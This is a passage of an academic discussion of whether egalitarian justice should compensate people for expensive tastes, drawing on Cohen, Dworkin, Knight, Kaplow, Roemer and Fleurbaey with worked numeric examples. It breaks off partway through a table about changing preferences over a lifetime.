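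A single pilgrimage can involve both kinds of burden. Suppose it requires a £300 journey to a distant shrine and a £200 offering whose point is that it hurts to give. The pilgrim would be happy for the shrine to be nearer, so the fare is incidental to the commitment. But refunding the £200 would undo the sacrifice, so the pilgrim would not want it back. Cohen's principle therefore supports a subsidy of at most £300. If the religion taught that the expense of the journey was part of the devotion, the pilgrim would have no claim to the fare either.

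Two members of one congregation could therefore have different claims to the same fare, depending on what they think the hardship is for. Officials applying the distinction case by case would have to ask believers which of their burdens they value. A general travel subsidy would avoid such questions, and pilgrims who wanted to pay their own way could turn it down.

### Opera houses and cultural centres

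Dworkin's test gives almost no support to subsidies for expensive arts. The economist Michael Rushton observes in his ArtsJournal column that people who love going to the concert hall seldom wish they didn't. Anyone who accepts the test needs another reason to fund an orchestra. Rushton suggests that many arts subsidies in practice accommodate expensive tastes, since they support inherently costly arts and leave cheap ones to the market. He does not claim that this is necessarily a good reason for the subsidies.

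Cohen's later view is more favourable to such subsidies than his earlier one, partly because it depends less on how a taste arose. Rushton grew up hearing his father's opera records, listened to little opera after leaving home, and returned to it in his thirties. He cannot say whether he chose the taste. Cohen would have needed to know this in 1989, but it mattered much less to his view in 2004, because someone who values opera may have a claim whether or not they chose to love it.

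Rushton's better examples, the Hmong Cultural Center in St. Paul and the Somali Museum in Minneapolis, have nothing to do with luxury. They serve small immigrant communities, generally of low income, in a country where popular culture is very cheap. Suppose a cultural centre costs $300,000 a year. That is $100 each for a community of 3,000 people, but $1 each for a community of 300,000. Members of the smaller community may want the same things from a cultural centre as everyone else, yet pay a hundred times as much because fewer people share their culture. This is a clear case of price luck, and Dworkin's view that other people's tastes are simply part of the background looks harsh here.

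The argument from price luck applies only to people whose welfare falls short of other people's, so it does not support every subsidy for costly art. A grant to an opera house, for example, lowers the price for all ticket holders, including rich ones. Cheap tickets for people on low incomes would fit Cohen's reasoning better.

The cost of opera is not fixed either. In reply to a reader, Rushton remarks that the cost of producing an opera is essentially "how much have you got?", because specialists who influence the company's decisions want the highest quality it can finance. A subsidy may then pay for more lavish productions and leave tickets as expensive as before. To that extent the price reflects the company's decisions, and a government that promised to compensate people for high prices would give companies less reason to keep prices down.

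### Knight's dilemma

After Cohen made an exception for judgmental tastes, the tastes he still refused to compensate were mainly brute tastes that people choose. Knight doubts that there are many of these. He imagines that Jerry acquires Cohen's liking for Diet Coke. If Jerry grew up with the taste, or acquired it from one sip after a bartender served him the drink by mistake, he did not choose it. If he set out to cultivate it, he presumably saw some value in doing so, so the taste is not brute.

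A chosen brute taste would therefore have to arise as a side effect of something else. Suppose Jerry orders a Diet Coke because he is curious, or because he has decided to live as a free spirit, and the first sip gives him the taste. He has judged that he should find out what the drink is like, or do whatever he feels like doing, but he has not judged the drink's merits. Knight argues that Cohen can treat this case in two ways, neither satisfactory.

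Cohen could restrict judgmental tastes to those based on a judgment about the object of the taste. Jerry values the experiment rather than the drink, so his taste would be brute and he would have to pay for it. But he could have avoided the taste only by acting against his own judgment, and Cohen said others could not reasonably expect that. Knight finds it arbitrary to excuse people who value the drink and charge people who value the experiment.

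Alternatively, Cohen could count a taste as judgmental if any value judgment led to it. This view is consistent, but almost every chosen taste would then qualify for compensation. Even someone who orders drinks by rolling dice values living by the dice. A person who acts on pure impulse and has never considered doing otherwise would still have a brute taste, but it would be odd to treat him more harshly than people who thought about their choices.

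That leaves the rare tastes that people could get rid of without expense, time or trouble. Someone who refuses a free and painless cure presumably has a reason, so the argument applies to them as well. Knight concludes that on the wider definition Cohen's view is almost the same as equality of welfare. Dworkin had made a similar charge, arguing that nobody fully chooses their tastes. Knight allows that people do choose some of their tastes, but argues that Cohen would have to compensate those people anyway.

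The difficulty extends beyond tastes to judgments about convenience. The shopper at Fortnum's, whose demands Cohen had called exploitative, judges that the walk to the street market is not worth the trouble. If people are excused from the costs of every judgment of this kind, others must pay for his groceries.

Cohen has a possible reply to Knight's dilemma. He was concerned about alienating people from what is deep in them, and neither Jerry leaving a drink untasted nor the shopper having to walk down the street would be alienated in that way. But Cohen would then have to give up his simple division between judgmental and brute tastes, because judgments can be shallow and a general commitment to spontaneity can be deep. People's claims would instead depend on how strong their commitments were, regardless of what they were committed to.

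Someone could also accept Knight's conclusion and defend equality of welfare, but they would then have to answer Dworkin's original objection about Louis.

### Does valuing something make a person less responsible?

Knight would keep Cohen's 1989 principle but change the account of responsibility that goes with it. He proposes that acting on a value judgment may make people less responsible for the tastes they acquire, and that this effect is greater the more difficult and painful it would have been to act against the judgment. If one theatre lover would have suffered anguish by turning away from the theatre and another would hardly have minded, the first may have a larger claim, even though both tastes are based on value judgments.

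In the steak example, Steve starts 40 units of welfare below Harry. If a deep conviction makes Steve responsible for only a quarter of the gap, 10 units of it should remain, so Harry gives him £5, which leaves Steve with 15 units and Harry with 25. If Steve's conviction is weak and he is responsible for three quarters of the gap, 30 units should remain, so Harry gives him only about £1.67.

Knight sees no reason to give value judgments a role separate from responsibility, for example by letting deeper commitments support larger claims. He argues that our response to a value judgment should depend on how the person came to hold it, whether they knew what it would cost, how others with similar convictions behave, and whether people have free will at all, which are all questions about responsibility. He leaves open whether justice requires compensation for tastes based on value judgments.

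But people ordinarily seem more responsible, not less, for what they do out of conviction. Suppose a woman jumps into a river to save a child and ruins a £200 coat. She is fully responsible for jumping in, and would say so herself. Many people would still think it unfair to make her pay for the coat, because nobody could reasonably have expected her to stay on the bank. This suggests, against Knight, that a value judgment can affect who should pay without making anyone less responsible. The example supports Louis less, since people want to pay for the coat partly because they agree that the child was worth saving. They may not agree with Louis about claret, and Cohen did not want his claim to depend on whether they do.

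### Snobs

People with snobbish tastes, who want things because they are expensive, pose a problem for both Cohen and Knight. In 2004 Cohen strongly hinted that society should compensate neither them nor people who had gambled on being able to afford a taste and lost. Knight finds this puzzling, as Dworkin did, because snobbish tastes clearly rest on value judgments, and Cohen gave no reason for excluding these judgments but not others.

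The amendment about religious guilt seems to give a reason. Snobs welcome the expense of their tastes, so the expense is not bad luck for them. In a footnote, Cohen set aside people who are glad that their taste is expensive. A snob would then resemble a believer whose religion demands a monument because monuments are costly.

The resemblance is imperfect. Suppose Vera loves a £5,000 watch because few people can afford one. She would not want the price to fall, but she would like to have £5,000. The believer wants to bear the cost himself, whereas Vera mainly wants the price to stop other people from buying the watch. The high price is intrinsic to her taste, but her lack of money is not. The amendment therefore explains why society need not make the watch cheaper for her, but it does not settle whether society should give her the money.

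There are other grounds for refusing Vera. If society paid for everyone who wanted such a watch, more people would wear one and it would lose its appeal. Cohen also agreed with Rawls that pleasure in discriminating against other people, or in restricting their liberty, has no claim to satisfaction. He suggested that egalitarians who care about welfare should count only inoffensive welfare. Vera's pleasure depends on other people going without, but she discriminates against nobody and restricts nobody's liberty, so only a broad definition of "offensive" would exclude her.

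On Knight's proposal, Vera's claim depends on how hard it would have been for her to value other things. If she grew up in a family that judged people by what they owned, her snobbery may be very deep, and she may be less responsible for it than someone who took up opera as an adult on a friend's recommendation is for loving opera. She would then have a stronger claim than the opera lover. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to say that what people value matters, as well as how deeply they value it. Scanlon's objective ranking of interests allows for this, but an appeal to responsibility alone does not.

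## Why people cultivate expensive tastes and when it pays

Vera wants an expensive watch because she is a snob. It is harder to explain why anyone would choose to develop an expensive taste in the sense that matters to egalitarians, which is a taste that makes welfare cost more. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, calls the choice irrational on its face and asks whether philosophers need to worry about people making it. He also suggests that people's reasons for making it could change what justice requires. Cohen had written that people have all kinds of reasons for developing expensive tastes but, as Kaplow notes, did not describe any.

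AIER's opinion piece *What preferences do you want?* uses an imaginary supermarket that sells preferences to show why cultivating expensive tastes is puzzling. A sensible shopper picks a preference for wine coolers over champagne, because someone who prefers wine coolers gets more satisfaction from a cheaper drink. The piece calls it irrational for a poor person to cultivate a taste for expensive things.

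Kaplow thinks philosophers may have neglected people's motives for cultivating expensive tastes because the motives are obvious when "expensive taste" has its everyday meaning, a taste for things with high prices. But someone with such a taste doesn't necessarily need more money to be equally well off. In Kaplow's example, one person prefers a good that costs $5, while another prefers a good that costs $10 and gets twice the benefit from it. If each has $60, the first can buy 12 of the $5 good and the second can buy 6 of the $10 good, and they end up equally well off. Someone who switched from the first preference to the second would have no loss of welfare to complain about.

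### Carelessness, whims, mistakes and perversity

Dworkin mentioned some motives for cultivating expensive tastes, and Kaplow examines these along with others. People may pick up a taste carelessly or on a whim. They may wrongly expect it to make them better off, or perversely acquire it knowing that it will make them worse off.

People who acquire an expensive taste through carelessness never weighed its cost against its benefits, so nobody can tell them they judged it worth the price. But compensating them could make carelessness more common. Kaplow points out that people insured against acquiring expensive tastes by accident would not seek out such tastes but might take less trouble to avoid them.

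Suppose Ann is about to try a new hobby. Researching it first would lower her welfare by 2 units and cut her chance of getting hooked from 20 to 10 per cent. Getting hooked would lower her welfare by 30 units, so the research would reduce her expected loss by 3 units, more than the 2 she gives up. If society compensated her for half of any loss from getting hooked, the research would reduce her expected loss by only 1.5 units, and she would do better to skip it. She has a reason to be careful only if she bears more than two thirds of the loss herself.

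Refusing compensation would deter few people who take up an expensive hobby on a whim, because someone who gives no thought to the cost of a hobby is unlikely to think about the rules on compensation. This gives some support to Dworkin's impression that a person who gets hooked on a whim has a more appealing claim than Louis.

Someone who cultivates an expensive taste by mistake has thought about the cost but got the facts wrong. If choices can be genuine to different degrees, as Cohen held, the strength of the person's claim should depend on how easily they could have found out the truth. A woman who asked several opera lovers whether she would enjoy opera, and got bad advice from all of them, has a stronger claim than one who ignored good advice.

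People who cultivate an expensive taste out of perversity, knowingly making themselves worse off for no purpose, may not be choosing well enough for others to hold them responsible for the result. This is so even though their full knowledge seems to make theirs the easiest claim to refuse. Kaplow suggests more generally that the reasons behind expensive tastes may have different moral implications from those usually associated with voluntary, rational choice. If the person had a purpose, such as annoying a parent, the choice was not really perverse, because they gave up some welfare for something they cared about more.

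### A better life by another standard

Dworkin set all these motives aside when he described Louis as deliberately trying to make his life better. Kaplow observes that this still doesn't explain why Louis would want an expensive taste. *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric* sets out Dworkin's answer, which depends on how Louis and his society measure welfare.

If Louis and society both measure welfare by enjoyment, or by how far people achieve the aims they happen to have, Louis cannot gain by sincerely changing his tastes. Even with full compensation, his change lowers the level of welfare that he shares with everyone else. But he may care more about something else. Dworkin imagined two scholars who both value creative work, but one would give up more social pleasure and reputation for it. Louis might similarly accept a little less enjoyment for a life he thinks more valuable, while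 asking society to keep his enjoyment equal to everyone else's.

Dworkin saw nothing improper in this request, but the thesis argues that Louis takes advantage of other people by pursuing one kind of welfare while they pay to maintain another. It also compares him to a racist who wants his own race to have more welfare, on the ground that both reject their society's conception of justice. This comparison seems unfair to Louis, whose view of a good life implies nothing about what other people deserve. The objection that other people pay for his choice is better, since they lose enjoyment and get none of what Louis gains.

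Dworkin also considered a society that measures welfare by people's own judgments of how valuable their lives are overall. If Louis still thinks his old life was as good as everyone else's, he is asking for more than equal welfare. But if he has concluded, on reflection, that his old life was worth much less than he had supposed, he is asking only for what society would have given him had he seen this from the start. His new taste then did not cause his shortfall, because he was already badly off without realizing it. Because Dworkin thought a society committed to equal welfare could not refuse this request, he turned to fair shares of resources.

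### A taste that suits a large income

In Dworkin's cases, Louis either values something that society does not measure or has come to think less of his old life. An expensive taste can also be worth cultivating when neither is true, if the old taste stops providing welfare beyond a certain point. Suppose Ann's old taste gives her 1 unit of welfare for each unit of resources she spends, up to 50 units of welfare. A new taste would give her half a unit for each unit spent, without limit. The last column shows what happens if she acquires the new taste and keeps the old one.

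| Spending | Welfare with the old taste | Welfare with the new taste | Welfare with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 125 |

The new taste is expensive because Ann needs twice as much to reach any level of welfare up to 50. But she can get above 50 only with the new taste. If she has to give up the old taste to acquire the new one, she is better off switching when she can spend more than 100 units.

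Ann does best if she keeps both tastes, since she can spend her first 50 units on the old one and the rest on the new. Most people who learn to enjoy something expensive probably keep their old tastes too. Someone who discovers claret and still likes beer needs no more money than before to reach any given level of welfare, so the puzzle concerns only people who enjoy their old pleasures less after acquiring new ones.

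With 200 units, Ann has no shortfall for society to make up, and she would acquire the taste without any promise of help. A claim could arise if she later lost her money and fell to 60 units, where her welfare would be 30 with the new taste instead of 50 with the old. If the chance of this loss is p, exchanging tastes gives her an average welfare of 100 − 70p, which exceeds 50 if p is below about 71 per cent. Ann might therefore reasonably take quite a large risk. But if society promised to bring her back up to 50 whenever she lost her money, other people would cover her losses while she kept any gains, and the exchange would raise her average welfare at any risk short of certainty.

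Strict equality of welfare can also discourage people from cultivating a taste that would do some good. Suppose Ann and Ben have 200 units each and both have the old taste, so each has a welfare of 50, with 150 units to spare. Ann exchanges her taste for the new one, and her welfare rises to 100. Ben cannot get above 50 however much he has, so the only way to make them equal is to take 100 units from Ann, even though giving them to Ben does nothing for him. Ann's welfare falls back to 50, so she has no reason to cultivate the taste unless Ben does too.

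### Cultivating a taste to get a larger share

A more cynical motive is to get more resources as compensation, but this confuses having more resources with being better off. In the original example with 120 units, Ann's new taste raised her share under equality of welfare from 60 to 80 units but lowered her welfare from 60 to 40.

Ann gains by her old preferences only if she can direct the extra resources to her old aims after she has stopped caring about them, or get her old preferences back. With her old taste, 80 units would have given her a welfare of 80. But she no longer has that taste, and if she spends the 80 units on claret, they do nothing for her old preferences.

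Ann might, for example, want above all to fund a village library, and sign a binding agreement to give it any increase in her share. The library then gets 20 units even if Ann, once she has acquired the taste, would rather spend them on wine. She is left with 60 units and, unless officials also compensate her for the gift, a welfare of 30. Or she might acquire a taste she can easily unlearn. If officials never revise shares once they are set, she can collect her 80 units, return to her old taste and have a welfare of 80 while Ben has 40. If they do revise the shares, she goes back to 60.

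Pretending to have the taste is much simpler. Ann tells officials that she gets only half a unit of welfare from each unit of resources, when she still gets a whole one. They give her 80 units and believe that she and Ben both have a welfare of 40, but hers is really 80. Dworkin regarded this as fraud, which is wrong under any theory of justice, so it is no special objection to equality of welfare.

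Officials who have to measure people's tastes still face the practical problem that people may lie about them. Refusing to pay for chosen tastes would not solve this, because someone who lies about having a taste can also lie about how they got it. Ignoring tastes altogether, as Rawls did, removes the reason to lie. Dworkin's rule nearly does too, but its exception for unwanted cravings would reward people for pretending they don't want tastes they are glad to have.

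### Protection and desert

Equality of welfare can give people bad incentives even if cultivating a taste to get the subsidy seldom pays. Kaplow argues that, in principle, only fully equal welfare would leave people indifferent to how expensive their tastes are. Partial compensation would still give them some reason to prefer cheap ones. Indifference is a problem because people who bear almost none of the cost of a taste may acquire it for a very small benefit.

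In the earlier example of 100 people who each had a welfare of 60, one person's new taste lowered everyone to about 59.4. Their combined loss was about 59, and the cultivator bore one hundredth of it. Suppose the cultivator, Ann, thinks the taste would make her more interesting. She values this as much as 5 units of welfare, but officials do not count it. Without compensation, she would lose 30 units and turn the taste down, but under equality of welfare she loses only about 0.6 and accepts it.

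Everyone else can reason the same way. Each person who cultivates the taste gains 5 and personally loses 0.6 or less, but once all 100 have done so, the common level of welfare falls to 6,000/200, or 30. Each has lost 30 units for a benefit worth 5. Making people bear the cost of their own tastes would have protected all of them, including Ann.

This argument does not imply that Ann deserves to be worse off. She has done nothing wrong, and a rule that charges people for their tastes is like a toll on a crowded road. The rule also need not make her bear the whole loss. To deter her, society has to make her bear only a little more than 5 of the 30 units she would lose, though people who wanted the taste more would have to bear more. Someone who thinks people should bear the results of their choices would make her bear all 30.

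The two arguments also apply to different people. Kaplow counts as chosen both the tastes people were born with but would have chosen anyway and the tastes they could change but keep. Some philosophers might hold people responsible for both kinds. But a charge can only influence decisions people actually make, so it may persuade someone to unlearn a taste but cannot affect which tastes they were born with. The incentive argument may also support charging people who had no choice, if officials cannot tell who chose their tastes and so must charge everyone. Those people could fairly object to bearing a loss so that others will behave better.

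Refusing compensation also doesn't deter people who would acquire the taste anyway. If Ann valued being more interesting as much as 40 units of welfare, she would accept a loss of 30 without any help. Michael, the footballer who is delighted with his new taste for cricket, is probably in this position. Nor can refusal deter people from tastes they acquired before anyone offered compensation. In these cases it only determines who bears the loss, so its defenders need a reason other than incentives, such as fair shares or responsibility. But not wanting the subsidy doesn't show that someone would have acquired the taste anyway. When Ann valued the taste at 5, she didn't want the subsidy, but she would not have acquired the taste without it.

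### The greatest total welfare

A utilitarian, who wants total welfare to be as large as possible, may refuse to compensate Ann even when compensation would not affect anyone's behaviour. Suppose Ann and Ben again share 120 units, but each extra unit now adds less welfare than the one before. Ben's welfare is the square root of his resources. Ann's welfare was the square root of hers, but her new taste has halved it. Total welfare is greatest when one more unit would add the same amount of welfare for either of them, which happens when Ben has four times as much as Ann.

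| Division | Ann's units | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, before the new taste | 60 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 15.5 |
| Equal shares, after it | 60 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| Greatest total welfare | 24 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Equal welfare | 96 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

Ann loses twice under utilitarianism, because her taste halves what she gets from her resources and she then loses more than half of them. Kaplow calls expensive tastes "doubly undesirable" under such a rule. The penalty would be the same if an illness had halved her welfare, so it doesn't depend on whether she is responsible.

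Kaplow limited this claim to expensive tastes that make additional resources less valuable to their holders. The taste that suits a large income makes additional resources more valuable once the old taste has reached its limit. Suppose Ann and Ben have 400 units between them, and Ann has the new taste while Ben has the old one. Ben gets nothing from any unit beyond his fiftieth, so a utilitarian would give him 50 and Ann 350. Cultivating the new taste would raise Ann's welfare from 50 to 175 and leave Ben no worse off.

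Usually, utilitarianism rewards people for making their tastes cheaper. Kaplow notes that everyone would be better off if everyone did so, and a government might therefore want to help. Tor Otterholt observes that policies to shape tastes would give governments another way to reach their goals, but would conflict with two standard assumptions of welfare economics, that preferences are stable and that people are the best judges of their own welfare. Anyone who discusses cultivated tastes has already given up the first assumption. As for the second, a lover of Berg's music could agree that she would be easier to satisfy if she preferred be-bop, and still object to an official trying to change her taste.

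## Rules that compensate for circumstances and not for preferences

Utilitarianism reduced Ann's share by the same amount whether a taste or an illness had halved her welfare. Dworkin wanted his insurance scheme to compensate people for the illness but not for the taste. The economist John Roemer pointed out in 1985 that the scheme can give the ill person less than an equal share. In his example, which Roemer and Trannoy set out in *Equality of opportunity* (2013), Andrea is healthy, while Bob needs twice as much wealth to reach any given level of welfare. Neither knows in advance which of them they will be, and both can insure against being Bob. If welfare rises with the square root of wealth, both dislike risk, but they will still arrange for Andrea to have two thirds of the wealth, because at equal shares an extra unit adds more to her welfare than to Bob's. Out of 120 units, Andrea gets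 80 and Bob 40, whereas equal welfare would require giving Andrea 40 and Bob 80.

Bob would do better if the buyers feared bad outcomes more. Dworkin replied that he would not use the insurance device where it had such results. Roemer and Trannoy think this is unworkable because he would need a way to identify those cases beforehand.

Other economists have looked for rules that directly compensate people for their circumstances. Bossert and Fleurbaey (1996), in *Redistribution and compensation*, examined several that remove the effects of some personal characteristics on income and preserve the effects of others. Fleurbaey later developed the approach in the book *Fairness, responsibility, and welfare* (2008). In the examples below, "circumstances" means the characteristics people are not responsible for, and "preferences" stands for those they are responsible for.

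### Two principles that conflict

Under the compensation principle, people with the same preferences should end up equally well off, whatever their circumstances, so a blind wine lover should be as well off as a sighted one. Under the equal-transfer principle, people in the same circumstances should get the same transfer, whatever their preferences, so Louis should get no more than a beer drinker in the same state of health. Together, the two principles seem to provide a way to help the blind child without subsidizing the champagne drinker, which equality of welfare did not.

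However, Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Compensation and Responsibility*, show that nobody can always satisfy both. Suppose four people differ in their productivity, c, and in the number of hours they prefer to work, r. Each of these is either 1 or 3, and there is one person of each kind. People work the hours they prefer, whatever the taxes, and end up with

final income = transfer + c × r.

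Of the two people who prefer to work one hour, the less productive one earns 1 and the more productive one earns 3, so the compensation principle requires the first to get a transfer 2 units higher. The two people who prefer three hours earn 3 and 9, so their transfers must differ by 6. But the equal-transfer principle requires people with the same productivity to get the same transfer. The difference between the low-productivity and high-productivity transfers must then be the same at one hour as at three, and it cannot be both 2 and 6. More money would not help, because the conflict does not depend on how much there is to distribute.

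The same example shows that an envy test that covers people's abilities can be impossible to pass. The low-productivity person who prefers three hours would rather have a high-productivity person's ability and transfer unless her own transfer is at least 6 higher. But the high-productivity person who prefers one hour would rather have the low-productivity person's ability and transfer if that transfer is more than 2 higher.

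The conflict arises because low productivity reduces income more for people who want to work longer. If final income were the transfer plus c plus r, low productivity would reduce everyone's income by 2, and giving less productive people 2 more in transfers would satisfy both principles. Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that when final income is a transfer plus earnings, the principles are compatible only if earnings are the sum of a part that depends on circumstances and a part that depends on preferences. In *A liberal egalitarian paradox*, Cappelen and Tungodden (2006) report a related conflict between a minimal egalitarian requirement and a minimal liberal one.

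Tastes often affect how much a misfortune matters. Suppose two people lose their sense of smell, and one loved wine while the other hardly notices the loss. Under the compensation principle, the wine lover should receive more, having fallen further behind other people with the same preferences. A defender of equal transfers can answer that both have lost the same sense, and that only a preference makes the loss worse for one of them. The wine lover can reply that the preference did no harm until the misfortune, for which nobody holds them responsible. Both arguments are reasonable, so people who agree about what counts as a circumstance may still disagree about how much compensation it warrants.

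### Conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence

Economists have proposed two main compromises. The first, conditional equality, sets transfers so that everyone would be equally well off if they all had a chosen reference preference. Suppose the reference preference is to work one hour. Low-productivity people would earn 1 and high-productivity people 3, so transfers of +1 and −1 would leave all four with 2.

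Egalitarian equivalence instead uses a reference circumstance, and makes each person as well off as they would be in that circumstance with the same transfer x. If the reference is a productivity of 1, each person's final income must be r + x, and the four final incomes add up to 8 + 4x. Total earnings are 16 and the actual transfers must sum to zero, so final incomes must also total 16, which makes x equal to 2.

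| Productivity and hours | Earnings | Transfer, conditional equality | Final income | Transfer, egalitarian equivalence | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 1 hour | 1 | +1 | 2 | +2 | 3 |
| Low, 3 hours | 3 | +1 | 4 | +2 | 5 |
| High, 1 hour | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| High, 3 hours | 9 | −1 | 8 | −4 | 5 |

Conditional equality satisfies the equal-transfer principle, since transfers depend only on productivity. It satisfies the compensation principle only for people with the reference preference. The two people who work one hour both end up with 2, but the two who work three hours end up with 4 and 8. Egalitarian equivalence satisfies the compensation principle, because people who work the same hours have the same final income. It satisfies the equal-transfer principle only for people in the reference circumstance. The two low-productivity people both get transfers of +2, but the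 two high-productivity people get 0 and −4.

The choice of reference has large effects. If conditional equality used three hours as the reference, the transfers would be +3 and −3, and the high-productivity person who prefers one hour would be left with nothing. If egalitarian equivalence used a productivity of 3, people who worked three hours would end up with 7 and those who worked one hour with 1, instead of 5 and 3. A fixed reference can also lead to transfers even when everyone's circumstances are equal. Suppose all four people had high productivity, and two preferred to work one hour and two preferred three. With a productivity of 1 as the reference, egalitarian equivalence would still take 2 units from each person who works three hours and give 2 to each who works one. Using the average productivity as the reference would avoid this.

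The rules also differ in how far people share the costs of one another's preferences, which was Ben's complaint about Ann. Suppose the high-productivity person who works three hours comes to prefer working one, so her earnings fall from 9 to 3. Under conditional equality, with the reference still at one hour, her transfer stays at −1 and she bears the whole loss of 6. Under egalitarian equivalence, with the reference still at a productivity of 1, x falls from 2 to 1. Her final income falls by 3, and the other three people lose 1 each. Anyone who objects to Louis mainly because other people pay for his project therefore has a reason to prefer conditional equality.

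In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, Fleurbaey (2007) applies both rules to gambling. He argues that nobody is responsible for being unlucky, even after choosing to take a risk, so luck is always a circumstance. Suppose everyone has 40 units. Cautious people keep theirs. Entrepreneurs invest theirs, and three quarters of them double their money while the rest lose it all. If the cautious attitude is the reference, conditional equality requires no further transfers, because everyone could have kept 40. Egalitarian equivalence, with average luck as the reference, gives every entrepreneur 60.

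Dworkin let losses from option luck stand, and Knight wanted to neutralize them. Fleurbaey can reach either result without holding anyone responsible for luck. In the wine course example, conditional equality would leave Ann with her loss if the reference were someone who declined the course. Egalitarian equivalence would support a transfer to her from Ben, who took the same course and had better luck.

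### Roemer's comparison by type

Both rules assume that officials can separate people's preferences from their circumstances. Roemer was more concerned that circumstances influence how people choose. His method, which he restates in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2024), divides the population into types, groups of people who share nearly the same circumstances, such as parental income, sex and race. It then ranks people within their type by an outcome such as income. Roemer counts two people at the 60th centile of their respective types as having made the same degree of effort, even if one studied many more hours than the other. He reasons that nobody is responsible for belonging to a type in which most people study little.

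An invented example shows how Roemer's method could work for expensive food, though he does not apply it to that case himself. Three people grew up on plain food and three on expensive food, and together they have 360 units of resources. Officials can vary shares by upbringing but must give the same share to everyone with the same upbringing.

| Upbringing | Welfare per unit | Welfare with 60 units | Share that equalizes the types | Welfare with that share |
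|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain food | 1.2 | 72 | 40 | 48 |
| Plain food | 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Plain food | 0.6 | 36 | 40 | 24 |
| Expensive food | 0.6 | 36 | 80 | 48 |
| Expensive food | 0.5 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Expensive food | 0.3 | 18 | 80 | 24 |

Two people each get 0.6 units of welfare from a unit of resources, so their tastes are equally expensive. But one has the most expensive taste among people raised on plain food, while the other has the least expensive taste among people raised on expensive food. Roemer's method gives 40 units to the first person and 80 to the second, so it compensates for the part of an expensive taste that is typical of people with a given upbringing and leaves individuals to bear the rest.

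This method is one way to decide how much of a shortfall to attribute to choice, a question Cohen left open. Its results depend on the list of circumstances, because any circumstance missing from the list counts as effort. If the person who gets 0.3 units has a medical condition that nobody recorded, officials using the method would hold them responsible for it. Roemer's remedy is to measure more circumstances, but if officials recorded so many that each person formed a separate type, there would be nobody to compare them with. Roemer opposed a collaborator's proposal to count brain scans as circumstances, because every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for the action.

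Roemer also argues that everything children do or experience before an age of moral consent, perhaps 16, is a circumstance. The woman who grew up eating plovers' eggs would then belong to a different type from the woman who started eating them at thirty. Even the second woman might not bear the whole cost of her taste, since people with her background might be unusually likely to acquire it.

The method can work without questioning individuals about their upbringing. Roemer and Trannoy imagine a health ministry that wants to equalize life expectancy between rich and poor. Both groups get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis. With a budget of $3,000 per person, the ministry does best to spend $13,027 on each case of tuberculosis and $686 on each case of cancer. If it wanted to maximize average life expectancy instead, it would spend $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis and $1,915 on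 each case of cancer. To work out these amounts, researchers need data on a sample of the population, but a hospital only has to diagnose the patient. Similarly, a government could subsidize heating fuel after finding that people who feel the cold have lower welfare, without asking anyone to prove that they feel it.

Roemer does not accept the equal-transfer principle. When everyone belongs to one type, his original formula favours whichever policy produces the highest average result. If Ann and Ben had the same circumstances and officials could give them different shares, Ann could get less than half because of her taste, as she did under utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Maniquet remark that no philosopher in this debate seems to have explicitly defended transfers to people who use resources more efficiently. Roemer and Trannoy now leave open how much people should be rewarded for effort. They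 object that equal transfers followed by free trade are not a neutral starting point, since what people can gain by trading depends on property laws that the state enforces.

### Taste as a preference or a circumstance

Suppose Ann is blind and has an expensive taste. Her blindness and her taste each halve the welfare she gets from a unit of resources, so she gets a quarter of a unit of welfare from it, while Ben gets a whole unit. The compensation and equal-transfer principles agree here, because the taste reduces welfare by the same proportion whether or not a person can see. The only remaining question is which of Ann's characteristics are circumstances.

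| Treated as circumstances | Ann's units | Ben's units | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness and taste | 96 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Blindness only | 80 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Taste only | 80 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 15 | 60 |

The first row is equality of welfare and the last gives both people equal resources. The two middle rows are identical, although one compensates Ann for her blindness and the other for her taste. The formula does not explain why compensating her for blindness is fair and compensating her for her taste is absurd. Fleurbaey and Maniquet acknowledge that the division between what calls for compensation and what does not has to come from outside their model. The theory therefore depends on the arguments of Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen about responsibility.

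In their slides *Inequality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy contrast Dworkin and Fleurbaey's view that people are responsible for their preferences with Cohen and Roemer's view that people are responsible for what they control. Roemer and Trannoy describe someone who grows up poor, does badly at an underfunded school and comes to dislike education, perhaps even identifying with that attitude. Cohen would not hold this person responsible for the resulting low income, while Dworkin presumably would. Cohen also mentioned a syndrome in which people with a certain brain injury crave expensive food. On the control view, their craving is a circumstance, whereas Dworkin would have to ask whether they were glad to have it.

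*Responsibility, Freedom and Social Justice* (2008) defends the preference view partly because freedom and autonomy matter, so people should be able to direct their own lives and satisfy their preferences. This is a good reason to let Louis drink claret and not to train him out of the taste, but it does not show that he should pay the full price, since a subsidy would leave him just as free.

Roemer and Trannoy avoid the dispute by letting each society decide what its members are responsible for, then working out the policy that follows. This is practical for a ministry, but it cannot show that the society has decided correctly. When the price of peyote rises sharply, the same theory gives a society reason to raise the tribe's subsidy if it counts religion as a circumstance, but allows it to refuse if it holds people responsible for their religion.

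## Original or acquired preferences as the basis of a claim

Because preferences change over a lifetime, a society that agrees on what people are responsible for must still decide which of their preferences to consult. Suppose Irene has modest tastes when she becomes an adult at 20. At 30 she comes to value opera and stops enjoying the quiet evenings she used to like. At 50 she loses interest in opera, returns to her old pleasures and regrets what she spent. She dies at 80.

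Everyone else has 60 units of resources a year and gets 1 unit of welfare from each. Irene gets 1.5 units of welfare from each unit of resources when her tastes are modest, at ages 25 and 60, and 0.5 when she loves opera, at age 40. To have the same welfare as everyone else, 60 units, she therefore needs 40 units of resources a year at ages 25 and 60, and 120 at age 40. The population is so large that her share hardly affects anyone else's. The table shows her yearly share under four views about which preferences ground a claim.

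| What grounds the claim | Units at 25 | Units at 40 | Units at 60 | Welfare at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preferences she started with | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
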